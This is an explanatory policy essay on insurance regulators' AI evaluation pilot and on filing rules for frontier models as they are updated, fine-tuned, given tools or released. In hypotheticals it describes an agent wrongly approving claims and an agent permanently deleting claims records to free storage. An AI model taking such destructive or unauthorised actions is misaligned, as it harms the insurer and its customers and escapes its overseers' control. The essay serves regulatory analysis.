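Regulators can begin with Exhibit A and stop there if the company uses little AI or uses it only for low-risk work. That saves time, but Exhibit C relies on the company's own judgment of which systems are high-risk. A company that underestimates its risks will therefore disclose less about them. Examiners can and should ask how the company made that judgment, especially if it lists no high-risk systems.

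Twelve states began testing the tool in March 2026. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, reports that regulators chose insurers partly by market share and expected reliance on AI. In August the pilot's leaders reported nearly weekly meetings and useful feedback from companies, but gave no example of a problem regulators had found by using the tool. By then they had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.

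In September the NAIC extended the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. The early draft already defined AI systems broadly, so the extension may matter most for insurers that didn't think of their ordinary predictive models as AI. The pilot's main known result is a revised set of questions. Regulators planned two rounds of public comment, then adoption at the fall meeting in November. Even after adoption, the tool would be optional for states.

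Imsirovic told regulators that if an insurer finds through monitoring that a model has drifted, it should be able to show that it responded, perhaps by limiting the model's use or adding human review. Insurers should also decide in advance which changes require a new test, Imsirovic said. When asked about governance, insurers most consistently told Imsirovic that a human is in the loop, but few had shown documents to support this.

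Connecticut has proposed going further by requiring insurers to test AI on an ongoing basis and have a way to halt unauthorized AI actions, as Rodriguez (2026) reported on December 4 in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. The state's 2024 bulletin set guidelines for governing AI and told insurers what documents examiners might request (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024). It also required an annual certification that the NAIC's model text did not, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024). Ongoing tests might catch a problem with a March update that a certification signed in January does not cover.

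Someone still has to decide which test results require action. In March, Connecticut's commissioner, Joshua Hershman, asked PwC consultants whether regulators should set specific limits on how far an AI system's performance may deviate. They replied that one limit would rarely suit every use. In one test they described, a model scored 90 percent for accuracy, but its apparent errors turned out to be mistakes by the people who had labeled the data.

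Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a monthly test has a 5 percent chance of flagging a model that works properly, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46 percent. A rule that stopped a model after every alarm would interrupt many good models. It would be better to run a second test before stopping the model, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait.

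A way to halt AI is useful mainly for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves. Unlike a rating factor, an agent can issue payments. If an agent pays 600 claims an hour, averaging $2,000 each, and starts approving claims it should refuse, stopping it after half an hour would still leave up to $600,000 to recover. Stolyarov gave regulators a worse example, an agent that permanently deletes an insurer's claims records to free up storage space. Stopping the agent afterward wouldn't restore the records, so the insurer would also have to deny it permission to delete them.

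### How a frontier model changes

Frontier models change in more ways than insurance models do. A developer can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust its safeguards or let it work longer on each task. Customers can connect the model to tools or train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning).

Some of these changes can greatly increase what a model can do without altering the model itself. Imsirovic cited tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which frontier models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. The models' performance improved by 59 percent when the limit on how much text they could process was raised from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of words). Imsirovic concluded that "approving the model may not be the same as approving the deployment."

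Tools matter for the same reason. The institute also studied more than 177,000 tools built for AI agents over 16 months. According to the NAIC minutes, the share of usage that changed something in an outside system rose from about a quarter to 65 percent. The number of servers through which agents could make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. A developer's tests before release could hardly have covered tools that other people had not built yet.

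Fine-tuning is harder to regulate because a small amount can remove safeguards that took the developer months to build. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. This sensibly spares businesses that make small adjustments, but removing a model's safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that computation, so computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is.

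An insurance department approves a rating plan for one kind of insurance in one state, but a general-purpose AI model has more uses than any reviewer could list. It might draft letters for one company and manage payments for another. The NAIC's draft suggests one way to divide responsibility. The developer would answer questions about the model, and the company using it would have to show that it suits the job. This would work reasonably well for banks and insurers, which have their own regulators, but it would do little about a criminal who uses the same model to plan an attack.

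A developer's own employees usually start using a frontier model before its release. California already receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but a summary can arrive months after that use began. A developer could also keep a list like the NAIC's Exhibit A, showing each unreleased model in use, what it has permission to do, and whether it is being used to build its successor. If legislators wanted approval before internal use, they could require a filing before a model moves from safety testing to ordinary work. Otherwise, a developer could describe months of ordinary work as testing.

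### One model's year under three rules

How often a developer would have to return to the regulator depends on which changes require a new filing. A rule might require one for every change, or only when the model's measured abilities rise past a threshold. Another option is to let the regulator approve a plan for future changes along with the model itself.

The FDA already approves plans of this kind for some medical devices, under a law Congress passed in 2022. A company whose software looks for tumors in scans, for example, can describe the updates it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those updates without a new submission. Insurers do something similar on a small scale when they file a formula that raises a home's insured value each year with inflation.

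Suppose all three rules cover internal use, and the regulator measures a model's ability by the percentage of a fixed set of hacking tasks it completes. Under the threshold rule, a developer must file for a new model, and again whenever the model's score is at least 10 percentage points higher than in the last filing.

The change plan allows the developer to strengthen safeguards, let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and retrain it on newer data. Each new version must pass a set of safety tests and score less than 10 points above the last filed version. The developer must file again before it offers the model to new groups of users, adds a tool that can spend money, allows more computation per task, or publishes the weights.

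| Month | Event | Hacking score | Every change | Threshold | Change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Employees start using the model | 40% | File | File | File, with the plan |
| March | The public gets access to a hosted version | 40% | File | No filing | File |
| April | The developer blocks a newly found way around the safeguards | 40% | File | No filing | No filing |
| May | The developer adds a tool for making payments | 41% | File | No filing | File |
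| July | A law firm fine-tunes the model on its contracts | 40% | File | No filing | No filing |
| August | Subscribers can use ten times as much computation per task | 54% | File | File | File |
| October | The developer retrains the model on newer data | 58% | File | No filing | No filing |
| December | The developer publishes the weights | 58% | File | No filing | File |

A rule requiring a filing for every change would produce eight filings in this table, but a real total could be far higher. If the developer adjusted its safeguards 40 times and customers made 500 fine-tuned versions, one model would generate 546 filings in a year. CAISI's past pace was about two evaluations a month. The rule could also make the model less safe, because a 30-day review of April's fix would leave the weakness open for another month.

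The threshold rule requires only two filings. It catches August's change, which a rule about retraining would miss because the model itself stays the same. But it misses the public release, the payment tool and the publication of the weights, which each change who can use the model or what damage it can do without making it better at hacking.

The change plan needs five filings and lets the safety fix go ahead immediately, so it seems the best of the three. It depends on the developer running the required tests honestly, and the regulator would need access to the results and the power to suspend the plan. The tests may also go out of date as models improve. An expiration date like Florida's would force the developer and the regulator to reconsider them.

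Measuring each score against the last filing matters too. If the developer retrained the model three more times and gained 4 points each time, comparing each version only with the one before would never trigger a filing. But the second of those versions would score 66 percent, far enough above August's 54 percent to require one.

None of the rules would work as well after December, because once the weights are public, other people can fine-tune the model or add tools without the developer's knowledge, and they have little reason to file anything. The December review would therefore have to consider the model without its safeguards and with the best tools and fine-tuning others are likely to add.
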